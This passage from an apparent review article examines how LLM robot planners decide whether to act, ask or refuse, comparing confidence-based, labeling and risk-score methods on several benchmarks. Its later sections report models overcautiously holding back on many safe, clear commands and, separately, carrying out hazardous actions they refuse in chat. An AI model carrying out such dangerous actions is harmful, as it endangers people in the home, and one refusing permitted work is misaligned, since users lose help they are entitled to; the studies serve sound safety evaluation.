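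Yuan and colleagues aim to keep every acceptable reading, which brings them closer than KnowNo to guaranteeing that the robot recognizes ambiguous commands. But their guarantee is an average over all commands, clear and ambiguous. Half of their 80 calibration commands were ambiguous, so a planner that met the 85% target could in principle miss a reading in 30% of the ambiguous ones if it made no errors on the clear ones. In a home where only one command in ten is ambiguous, it could miss a reading in every ambiguous command and still meet the target. A designer could avoid this by calibrating on ambiguous commands alone, though the lower cutoff would probably make the robot ask more questions about clear ones.

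## Do confidence-based methods work on everyday kitchen tasks?

Confidence-based methods did badly in the main independent test. In 2025, *AmbiK* tested KnowNo, LAP and a third conformal method, LofreeCP, on everyday kitchen commands. In most set-ups, the robot either never asked a question or nearly always did, whether or not the command was ambiguous. But some of the published scores contradict each other, and the paper's method of counting questions probably made KnowNo look worse than it is. The language models used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models) are also several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current planners.

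### A thousand pairs of commands

*AmbiK* contains 1,000 pairs of commands. The two commands in a pair apply to the same kitchen and differ in as few words as possible, but only one is ambiguous. Each kitchen is a text list of about 23 objects, and a typical command takes seven steps. KnowNo's kitchen commands take one step, with three or four objects in the scene.

The ambiguous commands fall into three types, according to what the robot would need to know to resolve them.

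| Type | Share | Ambiguous command | Detail in the clear version | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Put the chopped vegetables in a mixing bowl | The large bowl | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Crack two eggs into the blender | Chicken eggs, not goose eggs | Usually act |
| Safety | 15.5% | Heat some water and make black tea | Use the kettle, not the microwave | Usually act |

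The robot should ask about preferences because it can't guess them, but it shouldn't need to ask which eggs to use, since most people would know. The scoring is stricter than it appears from the table, because any question about common sense or safety counts as an error. As a result, only 420 of the 2,000 commands call for a question, and a planner that never asked would make the right decision on 79% of all commands.

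### The coffee and the mug

In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug, a glass mug, a milk glass, a coffee machine and a few other things. The clear command is to make coffee with the machine and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous command says only "a mug". The plans are the same until the robot has to pour the coffee, when a good planner would use the ceramic mug for the clear command and ask which mug the user wants for the ambiguous one. (Derner left out pairs of this kind, where either object would do.)

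The researchers scored the options that remained after conformal prediction in five ways.

| Measure | What it counts | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent coverage | Share of the keywords for the intended action that appear in the remaining options | If the keyword is "ceramic", keeping only the glass mug scores 0 |
| Help rate | Share of commands with more than one option left | Keeping both mugs counts as asking |
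| Correct help rate | Share of commands with the right decision about asking | Ask about "a mug" but not "a ceramic mug" |
| Set size correctness | Options in both the robot's set and the correct set, divided by options in either | Keeping one of the two mugs scores 1/2, and adding the milk glass to both scores 2/3 |
| Ambiguity differentiation | Share of pairs in which the ambiguous command leaves more options than the clear one | Two mugs for "a mug" and one for "a ceramic mug" counts |

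### How LofreeCP works

KnowNo and LAP need the model's letter probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. LofreeCP instead has the model answer the same question many times. It scores each answer by combining how often the answer appears, how widely the answers vary and how similar they are in meaning. If a model chose the ceramic mug in 12 of 20 answers and the glass mug in the other eight, a suitable cutoff would keep both. The rest of the procedure is ordinary conformal prediction.

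*AmbiK* was the first paper to use LofreeCP for robots. It fixed the method's two weights at 0.1, so tuning them might improve LofreeCP's results. It calibrated all three conformal methods to a target success rate of 80% on 100 commands, half of them ambiguous, and tested them on 800 others. For comparison, it ran the certain/uncertain prompt and a planner that never asks.

### The robot's questions had little to do with ambiguity

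The help rates below cover the main set-ups in *AmbiK*.

| Method | Model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo | Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| KnowNo | Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LAP | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% |
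| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP | Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LofreeCP | Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Certain/uncertain | All four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these methods showed the intended pattern of many questions about preferences and few about anything else. KnowNo with a Llama model asked about half the time regardless of the command. With the two GPT models, LofreeCP asked about preferences less often than about clear commands.

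The options the methods kept were usually wrong too. No conformal method reached 20% on set size correctness, and most scores were close to 0. The researchers suggest that the GPT models gave one option a much higher probability than the others, which usually left only that option.

### When no option is left

Overconfidence may be only part of the explanation, because the three conformal methods often kept no options. The appendix to *AmbiK* shows the sets of options they kept with GPT-3.5 for three randomly chosen pairs of commands, and 12 of the 18 sets are empty.

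In all three pairs, KnowNo kept one suitable option for the clear command and none for the ambiguous one. The original KnowNo asks for help when no option is left, so it would have acted on the clear commands and asked about the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous command depended on preference (whether to store sliced fruit in a glass or plastic container), so asking was correct. But the help rate in *AmbiK* counts a question only when at least two options remain, so by that measure KnowNo appears never to have asked.

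Three pairs are too few to show how often this happened, but KnowNo's intent coverage with GPT-3.5 was 28% on clear commands and 6% on preferences, which would make sense if many sets were empty. The 0% help rate could therefore include many cases in which the original KnowNo would have stopped and asked.

The test also left out KnowNo's extra option, "an option not listed here". Without it, the model has to choose among four actions even if all of them are wrong, and conformal prediction can't keep the right action if it isn't on the list.

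### Did the simple baseline do better?

The certain/uncertain prompt usually had the best intent coverage, as the results for two of the models show.

| Method | GPT-4, clear | GPT-4, preferences | Llama-3-8B, clear | Llama-3-8B, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 9% | 2% | 36% | 17% |
| LAP | 8% | 2% | 29% | 13% |
| LofreeCP | 14% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Certain/uncertain | 69% | 33% | 58% | 62% |
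| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that the simple prompt may be more effective than conformal prediction. It produced the intended action more often, partly because it always produced an action, while the other methods could return an empty set. This doesn't show that the prompt reliably identifies when to ask for clarification, since with GPT-4 it labeled the clear command certain and the ambiguous one uncertain in only 3% of pairs.

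The zeros in the last row are hard to believe. According to the appendix, the planner that never asks and the certain/uncertain baseline used the same prompt to write their single action, so their intent coverage should be about the same. The zeros probably come from how the researchers calculated the score, so they are poor evidence for the paper's claim that a robot can't rely on the model's first choice.

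### Two accounts of ambiguity differentiation

The text of *AmbiK* states that only LofreeCP reached even 10% on ambiguity differentiation. The table beside it shows KnowNo and LAP well above that, with scores of up to 40%. (The highest score, 44%, is LofreeCP's own.)

The definition in the appendix helps settle which is right. A pair counts only if the clear command leaves at least one option and the ambiguous command leaves more. The ambiguous command must therefore leave at least two options, which also counts as asking for help, so a method's score can't be higher than its help rate on ambiguous commands. The next table gives each published score, followed in brackets by the highest score the help rates allow, assuming the test commands had the same mix of types as the full dataset.

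| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 27% (0%) | 16% (0%) | 29% (55%) | 40% (51%) |
| LAP | 18% (0%) | 15% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 40% (8%) |
| LofreeCP | 28% (31%) | 20% (22%) | 3% (100%) | 44% (78%) |

Neither account is fully correct. Five of the published scores are impossible under the paper's own definition: KnowNo's and LAP's with both GPT models, and LAP's with Llama-3. Their true values should be near zero or below 10%, as the text states. But KnowNo's scores with the Llama models are possible, so the text is probably wrong to put them below 10%. The researchers' program may have produced the impossible scores by also counting pairs in which the clear command left no options and the ambiguous one left a single option.

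Even the scores that are possible are barely better than chance. A method that kept a random number of options, from one to four, for each command would score 37.5%, because that is how often it would keep more options for the ambiguous command than for the clear one. KnowNo scored 40% and LofreeCP 44% with Llama-3. A better measure would subtract the pairs in which the clear command left more options.

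### The same methods on KnowNo's data

To test whether harder commands explained the poor results, *AmbiK* reran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's own 300 kitchen tasks. KnowNo succeeded on 79% of them, almost exactly the target rate, and asked for help on 80% (85% in an appendix table). These results are fairly close to those Ren and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

The researchers conclude that KnowNo originally did well because its tasks were simple and uniform. That may be partly true, but a calibrated robot should ask more questions when the tasks get harder. With the same language model, KnowNo went from asking about at least 80% of commands to asking about none. A change in how the researchers counted questions would explain this better than a change in difficulty, although they note that the rerun used the original calculation method.

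KnowNo also asked for help too often on its own data. Of the 300 tasks, 170 are ambiguous and 130 are clear. If it asked for help on 80% of all 300 tasks, or 240, at least 70 of those requests were on clear tasks.

LAP and LofreeCP did much worse on these tasks, with success rates of 17% and 14%. Conformal prediction should come close to its target even when the model's confidence is unreliable. Both methods missed an 80% target by more than 60 points, which suggests that the right action was often not among the options, or that something went wrong in the calibration. Two appendix tables also disagree on LAP's intent coverage on AmbiK's clear commands with GPT-3.5, giving 2% and 41% for what seems to be the same set-up. These results are therefore weak evidence against Mullen and Manocha's finding that LAP needs less help than KnowNo.

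### Later results

Two later studies suggest that having the model judge ambiguity directly helps. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) compared ways of scoring uncertainty on KnowNo's kitchen tasks. KnowNo's score correlated at 0.34 with the result it was supposed to predict, where 1 would be perfect. A separate estimate of the command's ambiguity reached 0.43, and combining the two did not improve on that.

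Full results on AmbiK with current models don't seem to exist. The closest are in Derner's study, which mixed 171 pairs about preferences from AmbiK with clear, infeasible and unsafe household commands from other sources. Derner adapted KnowNo's method to classify commands instead of choosing between actions. The model labels each command ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and conformal prediction determines which labels to keep. The robot acts if only "clear" is left, refuses if the only labels left are "infeasible", "unsafe" or both, and otherwise asks.

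The conformal method had an average penalty of 0.40 per command, compared with 0.83 when the model chose directly whether to execute, ask or refuse. Repeated labeling therefore helped, though it took ten calls to the model instead of one, and the conformal method also used 432 labeled commands for calibration. The conformal part may not have mattered much, since a plain cutoff on the probability of the most likely label, set with the same labeled commands, had a penalty of 0.37.

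Newer models can still be confidently wrong. The next table shows how many household commands each model labeled "clear" all ten times, and how many of those had a different correct label.

| Model | Without reasoning | With a short reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31 wrong of 176 (18%) | 8 wrong of 163 (5%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 wrong of 134 (11%) | 5 wrong of 142 (4%) |
| Gemma 4 | 38 wrong of 199 (19%) | 11 wrong of 176 (6%) |

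Some of these may be disputable labels rather than mistakes by the model. But when all ten answers agree, no threshold on the vote can separate the mistakes from the commands that really are clear. Derner's own method adds the model's numerical ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the command is. This lowered the penalty to 0.28, so the ratings seem to pick up some problems that the votes miss.

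## Can planners tell ambiguous commands from infeasible ones?

Recent models can usually tell ambiguous commands from infeasible ones when prompted to label them, but they may still respond to both with a question. In 2023, the best method in the main study correctly labelled 71% of commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. In November 2026, three small models correctly labelled 93–99% of commands to two workplace robots, with "unsafe" as a fourth option. But in another test, where the same models had to choose directly between acting, asking and refusing, they responded to most of the infeasible commands with a question.

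### Why the difference matters

If there are two mugs on the counter, a robot can find out which one the user wants by asking "Which mug would you like?" Asking "Which toaster would you like?" when there is no toaster can't help, and it suggests to the user that the kitchen has one. A robot can also make the opposite mistake and report that an ambiguous command is impossible. A user who hears "I can't bring the mug" may give up on the robot, although one more word would have made the command clear.

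Derner assigns a penalty of 1 to asking about an infeasible command and 3 to refusing an ambiguous one. If a command is infeasible with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, asking has an average penalty of p and refusing has an average penalty of 3(1 − p). The robot should therefore refuse only when p is above 3/4. Derner also tried penalties of 0.5 for asking about an infeasible command and 5 for refusing an ambiguous one, which raise the threshold to 10/11, or about 91%. Under both sets of penalties, a robot that can't tell whether a command is ambiguous or infeasible should ask.

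Asking for clarification may not reveal whether a command is ambiguous or infeasible, though. In Derner's test dialogues, a scripted user answers the robot's request for clarification. The answer supplies the missing detail if the command was ambiguous, but if it was infeasible, the user says, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." That answer gives the robot no new information, and the user now expects it to act.

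A better reply to an infeasible command might be "There is no toaster. Shall I use the oven?", which reports the problem and asks about an alternative. Tests score such replies differently. *OntoPlan* treats a request for clarification or an alternative as the best response to an infeasible command. TRUST-NAV, a 2026 benchmark, accepts only a rejection. Yeke and colleagues count asking and rejecting as the same thing.

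### How CLARA labels a command

CLARA, the 2023 method of Park and colleagues, first decides whether a command is clear. If it isn't, CLARA then decides whether the robot could do the task at all. The method has six steps:

1. The program picks a few of its stored examples at random and puts them in the prompt. Each shows a command, a list of objects and the right action. The program also shuffles the list of objects in the current scene.
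2. It adds a phrase telling the language model to consider the ambiguity of the goal, and the model writes the robot's next action.
3. It repeats this with new examples and a new order until it has 15 answers.
4. It takes the object or person named in each answer and turns the words into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. The uncertainty score is the average distance between all pairs of answers.
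5. If the score is below a threshold, the command counts as clear and the robot acts.
6. Otherwise, a new prompt describes the robot and its skills and asks whether it can do the task. "Yes" means that the command is ambiguous, and "no" means that it is infeasible.

If the command is ambiguous, the model also writes down what is missing and a question for the user. The user's answer goes into the prompt, and the process starts again.

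Park and colleagues used shuffling because language models are sensitive to irrelevant details, such as which example comes last. They expected changes in these details to alter the model's answers to unclear commands but not to clear ones. The method needs only the model's written answers, so it also works with models whose probabilities are unavailable.

### A worked example

Suppose the command is "pick a block" and the scene has a red, a yellow and a blue block. To keep the arithmetic short, Park and colleagues use three answers instead of 15. The model picks the yellow block, then the red one, then the blue one. The distances between the answers are 2.5 for yellow and red, 1.7 for yellow and blue, and 2.3 for red and blue, so the score is

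(2.5 + 1.7 + 2.3) / 3 ≈ 2.2.

(The paper gives 2.1.) If the command had been "pick the red block", the model would probably have named the red block every time, and the score would have been 0.

The program scores a sample of clear commands and sets the threshold at the value that 80% of the scores fall below. The paper's thresholds are 1.24 for a cooking robot and 1.5 for a simulated household, and this command's score of 2.2 is above both. CLARA therefore moves to the second stage and prompts the model to judge whether a robot that can pick up objects can pick a block. The model's answer is that it can, given more information. This makes the command ambiguous, so the robot asks how it should choose the block.

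The threshold makes the robot ask unnecessary questions about some clear commands. By design, about one clear command in five scores above it, and the second stage can only label a command ambiguous or infeasible. Since the robot can do what a clear command asks, the model should judge it feasible, so the command is labeled ambiguous and the robot asks a question. In a simulation with blocks and bowls, CLARA with InstructGPT asked questions about 72% of ambiguous commands and 27% of clear ones. It still distinguished the two much better than Inner Monologue, which asked questions about 88% of each.

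The first stage also depends on the model's answers varying. If the model names the ceramic mug all 15 times, the score is 0 even if there is a glass mug beside it. If it alternates between the two, the score may still be low, because "ceramic mug" and "glass mug" are similar phrases. CLARA can miss an infeasible command in the same way. If the model replaced a missing washing machine with the shower every time, CLARA would treat the command as certain and never check whether the task was possible.

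### What CLARA achieved in 2023

Park and colleagues tested CLARA on SaGC, a dataset they made with the help of a language model. It has 1,749 clear commands, 1,560 ambiguous ones and 1,917 infeasible ones, for cooking, cleaning and massage robots in 15 scenes. Many of the infeasible commands are jobs for another robot. For example, "person wearing black shirt wants a glass of water" is infeasible for the massage robot.

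For comparison, Park and colleagues used two methods that rely on prompts alone. Inner Monologue learns from examples in the prompt, which here included feasibility checks as well as questions. CLAM, a 2022 method for chatbots, has the model judge whether a question is ambiguous before answering it. They adapted CLAM to have the model label each command certain, ambiguous or infeasible, without seeing any examples. The table shows how often each method chose the right label.

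| Method | LLaMA 7B | GPT-3.5 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | 36.8% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| CLAM, adapted | 36.2% | 37.6% | 53.2% |
| CLARA | 44.7% | 55.6% | 71.0% |

With LLaMA, a small open model, the two prompting methods did no better than a program that labeled every command infeasible, which would score 37%. CLARA did best with all three models.

CLARA's advantage came from combining the two stages, not from a much better uncertainty score. With InstructGPT, its score had an AUROC of 0.870, barely above the 0.867 of normalized entropy, an older measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words. Normalized entropy needs the model's probabilities, which GPT-3.5 did not provide. With GPT-3.5, CLARA's score had an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.628 for the one alternative that worked.

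Park and colleagues don't report how often CLARA confused ambiguous commands with infeasible ones, but we can make a rough estimate. If 80% of the clear commands passed the threshold as intended, CLARA must have labeled about two-thirds of the unclear ones correctly to reach 71% overall. The remaining third would include unclear commands labeled clear, as well as ambiguous commands labeled infeasible and infeasible ones labeled ambiguous.

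The team also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the labels. BERT reached 71.6% accuracy with 500 labeled commands and 92.6% with 1,000, the latter well above CLARA. But when it was trained on two types of robot and tested on the third, its accuracy averaged only 33.3%. It had probably learned which topics and phrases suit each robot, which helps little with a new one. For a new robot, CLARA needs a new description, new examples and a new threshold, but no training.

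On a real arm that hands objects to people, CLARA with InstructGPT labeled 16 of 18 commands correctly, Inner Monologue 13 and CLAM 10. The infeasible commands were fairly easy to recognize from the verb alone. They asked the robot to wipe a desk, smash something or put it on the ground, but it can only pick things up and hand them over. A request to hand over a can of cola that wasn't there would have been a harder test.

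### Where CLARA goes wrong

The paper describes several failures, and most of them would lead the robot to say the wrong thing.

Familiar words can lead a model to treat an impossible command as possible. A user told the cooking robot to clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana. The robot can't clean, but the mention of cooking led the model to answer that the robot could do the task, so CLARA labeled the command ambiguous. A cleaning robot that could only clean and wipe was also told to "Organize the desk". The model answered that the robot could, and made up an "organize" skill that the robot lacked and no reply from the user could have supplied.

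The reverse error happened with "Give a massage in the kitchen". The command didn't mention a person, and the model labeled it infeasible on the grounds that massaging in the kitchen was not one of the robot's skills. The massage robot could have asked who wanted the massage.

CLARA can also fail to flag an ambiguous command. "Cook something delicious for me" scored 1.22, just under the cooking robot's threshold of 1.24, so the robot planned to heat bacon and bread. Many users would be happy with that plan, though the dataset labels the command ambiguous.

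Even when a planner correctly labels a command as ambiguous, its question may be incomplete. For "Give someone something to drink", the robot asked who should get the drink but not which drink to give them.

When a robot hasn't seen an object yet, its planner can also confuse uncertainty about where to look with ambiguity in the command. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, a user wanted the robot to put a saltshaker in a drawer. In one run, the robot searched the counters and shelves until it found the saltshaker in a cabinet. In another, the user first said only "something" and then specified the saltshaker. The robot looked on one counter, its uncertainty rose to 2.14, and it asked the user where the saltshaker was. The command was clear by then, and the robot was uncertain about where to look next. CLARA uses a single score for both kinds of uncertainty, and Park and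 colleagues suggest separating ambiguity in the command from ambiguity in the plan.

### Three risk scores instead of one

*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, from September 2026, keeps the possible problems apart from the start. Before any planning, a language model reads the command and a text summary of the robot's map, and gives three scores between 0 and 1:

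- **Ambiguity (a):** several places or objects fit the command, as in "Go to the chair".
- **Absence (h):** the command mentions something that isn't on the map, as in "Go to the piano". The paper calls this hallucination.
- **Conflict (c):** the things mentioned exist but not in that combination, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom.

The program combines them into an overall risk,

R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c,

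and then goes down this list until one of the conditions holds.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| h is above 0.80, or c is above 0.85 | Reject |
| a is above 0.40 | Ask |
| R is at most 0.30 | Act |
| R is at most 0.70 | Ask |
| R is above 0.70 | Reject |

If the robot is to act, a planner looks up the objects on the map and writes the route. If it finds a problem, it can still ask for clarification or reject the command.

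The first condition is needed because an average can hide a serious problem. If a user asks for a piano, h might be 0.9 and the other two scores zero. The overall risk is then only 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the robot would ask a pointless question. The limit on h makes the robot reject the command instead.

With the paper's numbers, however, the last condition never applies, because a command that gets past the first two has a risk of at most 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.695. And if a command has an absence score of 0.70 and its other scores are 0, the risk is 0.28, so the robot acts without asking. When the other scores are 0, the robot asks about a possibly absent object only if the absence score h is between 0.75 and 0.80, and it never asks about a possible conflict. A question would be most useful in doubtful cases like these, though they may be rare if the model mostly gives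 scores near 0 or 1. The paper doesn't report whether it does.

### TRUST-NAV's results

The researchers tested this system on TRUST-NAV, their benchmark of 206 commands for a robot that drives around a simulated apartment with eight rooms or areas. They compared it with two plain planners that could also choose to act, ask or reject. One read a list of objects and rooms without their positions. The other used software tools to search the full map and measure distances, as this system's planner does. All three used GPT-5.4 Mini. The table shows how often each made the right choice.

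| Commands | Number | Right choice | Plain planner with list | Plain planner with tools | With risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One destination | 34 | Act | 97.1% | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| Several destinations | 61 | Act | 93.4% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Ambiguous | 41 | Ask | 78.0% | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Absent object | 40 | Reject | 67.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Conflict | 30 | Reject | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
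| All | 206 | | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The system with risk scores detected ambiguity and conflicts best, but the differences were only a few commands. It asked about 36 of the 41 ambiguous commands, four more than the planner with the list, and rejected 29 of the 30 conflicts, compared with 26 for each plain planner.

The new system did worse than the planner with tools on commands with absent objects, whose absence a search of the map should reveal. Even a simple program without a language model did as well as the new system on these commands. The program looks for the nearest object that matches a word in the command and gives up if nothing matches. It rejected 82.5% of the commands with absent objects, but never asked about an ambiguous one.

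The risk scores also made the robot more cautious about clear commands. It failed to act on 20 of the 95 (21%), compared with five (5%) for the planner with the list. The new system made 13 more correct choices than that planner on problem commands but 15 fewer on clear ones. In a home, where most commands are probably clear, the planner with the list would be the better choice unless wrong actions were much worse than needless questions.

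Its plans were also worse. On the 61 commands with several destinations, it produced the right route 42.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the planner with the list and 65.6% for the one with tools. The paper attributes this drop to caution, but caution can explain only part of it. The system attempted 44 of the commands and got 26 routes right (about 59%), while the planner with tools attempted 48 and got 40 right (about 83%). A layer that only decides whether to plan shouldn't make the plans worse, so something else must have differed between the two systems.

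The paper doesn't report what the robot did when it failed to reject a command involving an absent object. Asking "Which piano?" and going to look for one both count as errors, so we can't tell from these results how often the planners mistook infeasible commands for ambiguous ones.

### The right label but the wrong reply

Derner tested the same three small models, with and without reasoning, on 198 of the TRUST-NAV commands, of which 91 were clear, 39 ambiguous and 68 infeasible. Derner compared the one-word reply (execute, ask or refuse), the same reply when the prompt stated the penalty for each kind of error, and the conformal method based on ten labels.

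Derner doesn't break down the replies by type of command, but the averages put limits on how many infeasible commands received a question.

| Method | Asked, all commands | Asked, infeasible commands | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word reply | 56% | At least 59 of 68 | 0.40 |
| One-word reply, penalties stated | 34% | Between 14 and 25 of 68 | 0.19 |
| Ten labels | 29% | At most 4 of 68 | 0.11 |

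The models could evidently tell that these commands were infeasible, since almost none led to a question when the models labeled them. But nearly all did when the models chose a reply directly. Stating the penalties removed most of these questions without any extra model calls.

The wording of the prompts may explain much of the difference. The labeling prompt defines a command as infeasible if a necessary object, location or ability is missing. The prompt for a one-word reply doesn't explain when to refuse, and "refuse" is an odd word for telling a user that an object, such as a piano, isn't there. A model that chose to ask might have followed up with a sensible question, such as whether the user meant something else. *OntoPlan* would count that as the best response, but TRUST-NAV's labels count it as an error. The one-word replies don't show whether the models' questions would have been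 helpful.

Derner's commands for two workplace robots test the labels more strictly. For each robot, Derner wrote each of 25 tasks as a clear, an ambiguous, an infeasible and an unsafe command, so a command's topic doesn't reveal its label. In a workshop with three types of bolt, for example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous. Depending on the model, the most common of the ten labels was right for 93.4% to 99.4% of the commands. The lowest figure means about 12 errors in 181 commands, including any confusion with clear or unsafe ones.

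On household commands, the range was lower, from 82.3% to 94.9%. The infeasible commands in that set ask for a variant of something the kitchen has, such as a flavor or material that isn't on the list. A model has to notice that the listed tea is not the kind requested, which is harder than noticing that an apartment has no piano. The workplace robots also had complete lists of objects, which a robot looking around a real kitchen wouldn't have.

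Splitting the decision into separate questions, as CLARA does, worked less well with these models. Derner had them answer yes or no to whether a command was unsafe, then infeasible, then ambiguous. The robot acted if all three answers were "no". The average penalty was 0.31 on TRUST-NAV and 0.40 for the workplace robots, compared with 0.11 and 0.05 for the ten labels. In the workplace tests, the robots asked so few clarifying questions that this method must have missed an average of at least 10 of the 46 ambiguous commands. It isn't a direct test of CLARA, because it made three calls to the model instead of ten and left out CLARA's repeated sampling.

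Derner also applied TRUST-NAV's weights and thresholds to the new models' own scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. With the settings from the TRUST-NAV team's experiments, the penalty on their benchmark ranged from 0.06 for Gemma 4 with reasoning to 0.34 for GPT-6 Luna without it. With the default settings in the team's released code, it ranged from 0.51 to 1.37. A robot that asked about every command would have a penalty of 0.80, so thresholds that suit one model can make another do worse than if it always asked. A designer who changes the language model would need to check the thresholds again.

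## Do planners respond differently to dangerous commands and unclear ones?

Recent models respond differently to the two, but they are often cautious in the wrong way. In a November 2026 test, the strongest models almost never carried out a harmful command, and they handled harmful commands better than unclear ones. They also held back on more than 40% of safe, clear commands. Planners from 2024 accepted nearly every command, so they hardly distinguished dangerous commands from unclear ones.

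### Three kinds of danger

A command can be dangerous in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Danger | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is harmful | "Break the vase and leave the pieces on the floor" | Refuse |
| The goal is harmless, but one reading is dangerous | "Put the bowl in the microwave", with a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter | Ask, or choose the safe reading |
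| The goal is harmless but needs a precaution | "Cook a potato on the stove, then water the plant" | Act, but turn off the burner before watering the plant |

Choosing the plastic bowl (assuming it is microwave-safe) is usually better than asking which of the two to use, because the robot shouldn't microwave the metal one even if the user picks it. *AmbiK* takes the same view of its safety commands. But a question would help if the soup the user wants to heat is in the metal bowl, since the robot could offer to pour it into the plastic one.

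Refusing is wrong in both the bowl and potato examples because the robot can safely do what the user wants. The potato example is harder for a planner in one respect, because the plan needs a step the user never mentioned.

### Early planners refused very little

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planning systems in a simulated home. The benchmark has 300 detailed hazardous commands and 300 safe counterparts. One hazardous command is to microwave an egg, and its safe counterpart is to microwave a potato. Another 100 tasks describe a hazard at four levels of abstraction, and 50 longer tasks need a precaution.

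With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious system, ReAct, rejected 10% of the detailed hazardous commands. ProgPrompt rejected 7%, a third system rejected 5%, and the other six rejected none. ProgPrompt also reached the dangerous end state in 51% of these tasks. Some systems did less damage, mainly because they planned badly.

The prompt was partly responsible because it specified a list of actions from a fixed set and didn't mention refusing, so a planner had to break the format to object. RoboAbstention's default prompt didn't mention refusing either.

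ReAct also rejected abstract commands more often than concrete ones. It rejected 48% of the most abstract commands, such as causing harm to people or property, but 19% of the most concrete, such as putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on. GPT-4 seems to have recognized the word "harm" more easily than the danger that an egg would explode. Recognizing such words is of limited use in a home, where people usually give concrete commands.

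A planner's refusal rate is also a poor indicator of whether it takes precautions. ReAct completed only 4% of the precaution tasks safely, mostly because it seldom finished them. A system called KARMA refused none of the hazardous commands, yet completed 70% of the precaution tasks safely and 11% unsafely.

### Newer models still accept many hazards

Yin and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much better on the precaution tasks but only slightly better on the other hazardous tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models carried out harmful commands from the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 30.1% of the time, GPT-4o 21.2% and the small Qwen3-8B 15.6%. These aren't rejection rates, and the small model may have done the least harm because it was the least capable.

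All the models became less safe when they could consult notes on how they had completed harmless tasks. Claude's rate rose to 39.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that notes about past refusals reduced the harm, but also made the agents refuse harmless commands more often.

Planners refuse far more often when the harm is obvious. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a planner using GPT-4o rejected 84.67% of commands to harm people. In *RoboSafe* (2025), planners without added protection rejected an average of 2.33% of commands whose danger depends on context, such as putting a fork in the microwave and turning it on.

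Even the strongest models of 2026 can miss such hazards when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five risky tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot using camera images. No model controlling the robot refused the burner task, even when told what the objects were.

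Some of the refusals expressed uncertainty. On the physical robot, the models refused to stab a doll in 69 trials before the arm moved, and in 35 of them the reason was that the doll might be a real baby. A closer look or a question could have settled that, but the test gave the models no separate way to ask.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless-sounding commands that the scene makes dangerous, such as lighting a candle just below a curtain. Six models took the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered a question in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. These figures include cases where the model first declined but gave in when the user insisted. The increase came from the three open-weight models, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10%. In 73% of all unsafe cases, the model had flagged the hazard before acting.

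### A safety check before the first movement

If models recognize hazards but act anyway, a separate check could help. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra on a real robot arm, in 15 trials with well-known dangers. A survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), reports that the model refused none of the 15 hazardous commands while controlling the arm, but declined all 15 when researchers first asked whether it would carry them out. When asked about 15 harmless commands, it declined none. The sample is small, but the check takes only one question.

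Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, use a debate between several models instead:

1. Three models each label the command safe or unsafe and give their reasons.
2. A critic, also a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for logic (L), identification of risks (R), evidence (E) and clarity (C).
3. The program combines the scores: S = 0.3L + 0.3R + 0.3E + 0.1C.
4. The models read each other's answers, scores and criticisms, then revise their own answers.
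5. The debate ends when all three agree. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the majority decides.

Suppose the command is to put a ceramic bowl in the microwave, and one model generates the objection that the bowl might have a metal rim, although nothing suggests it does. Using invented scores, the objection gets 70, 80, 10 and 90, for an overall score of 57. A second model's response, that ceramic is safe to microwave, gets 90, 60, 90 and 90, for an overall score of 81, which gives the first model a reason to change its answer.

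The next table shows how often each method rejected unsafe and safe commands. With the safety prompt, a single model reasons step by step about the danger.

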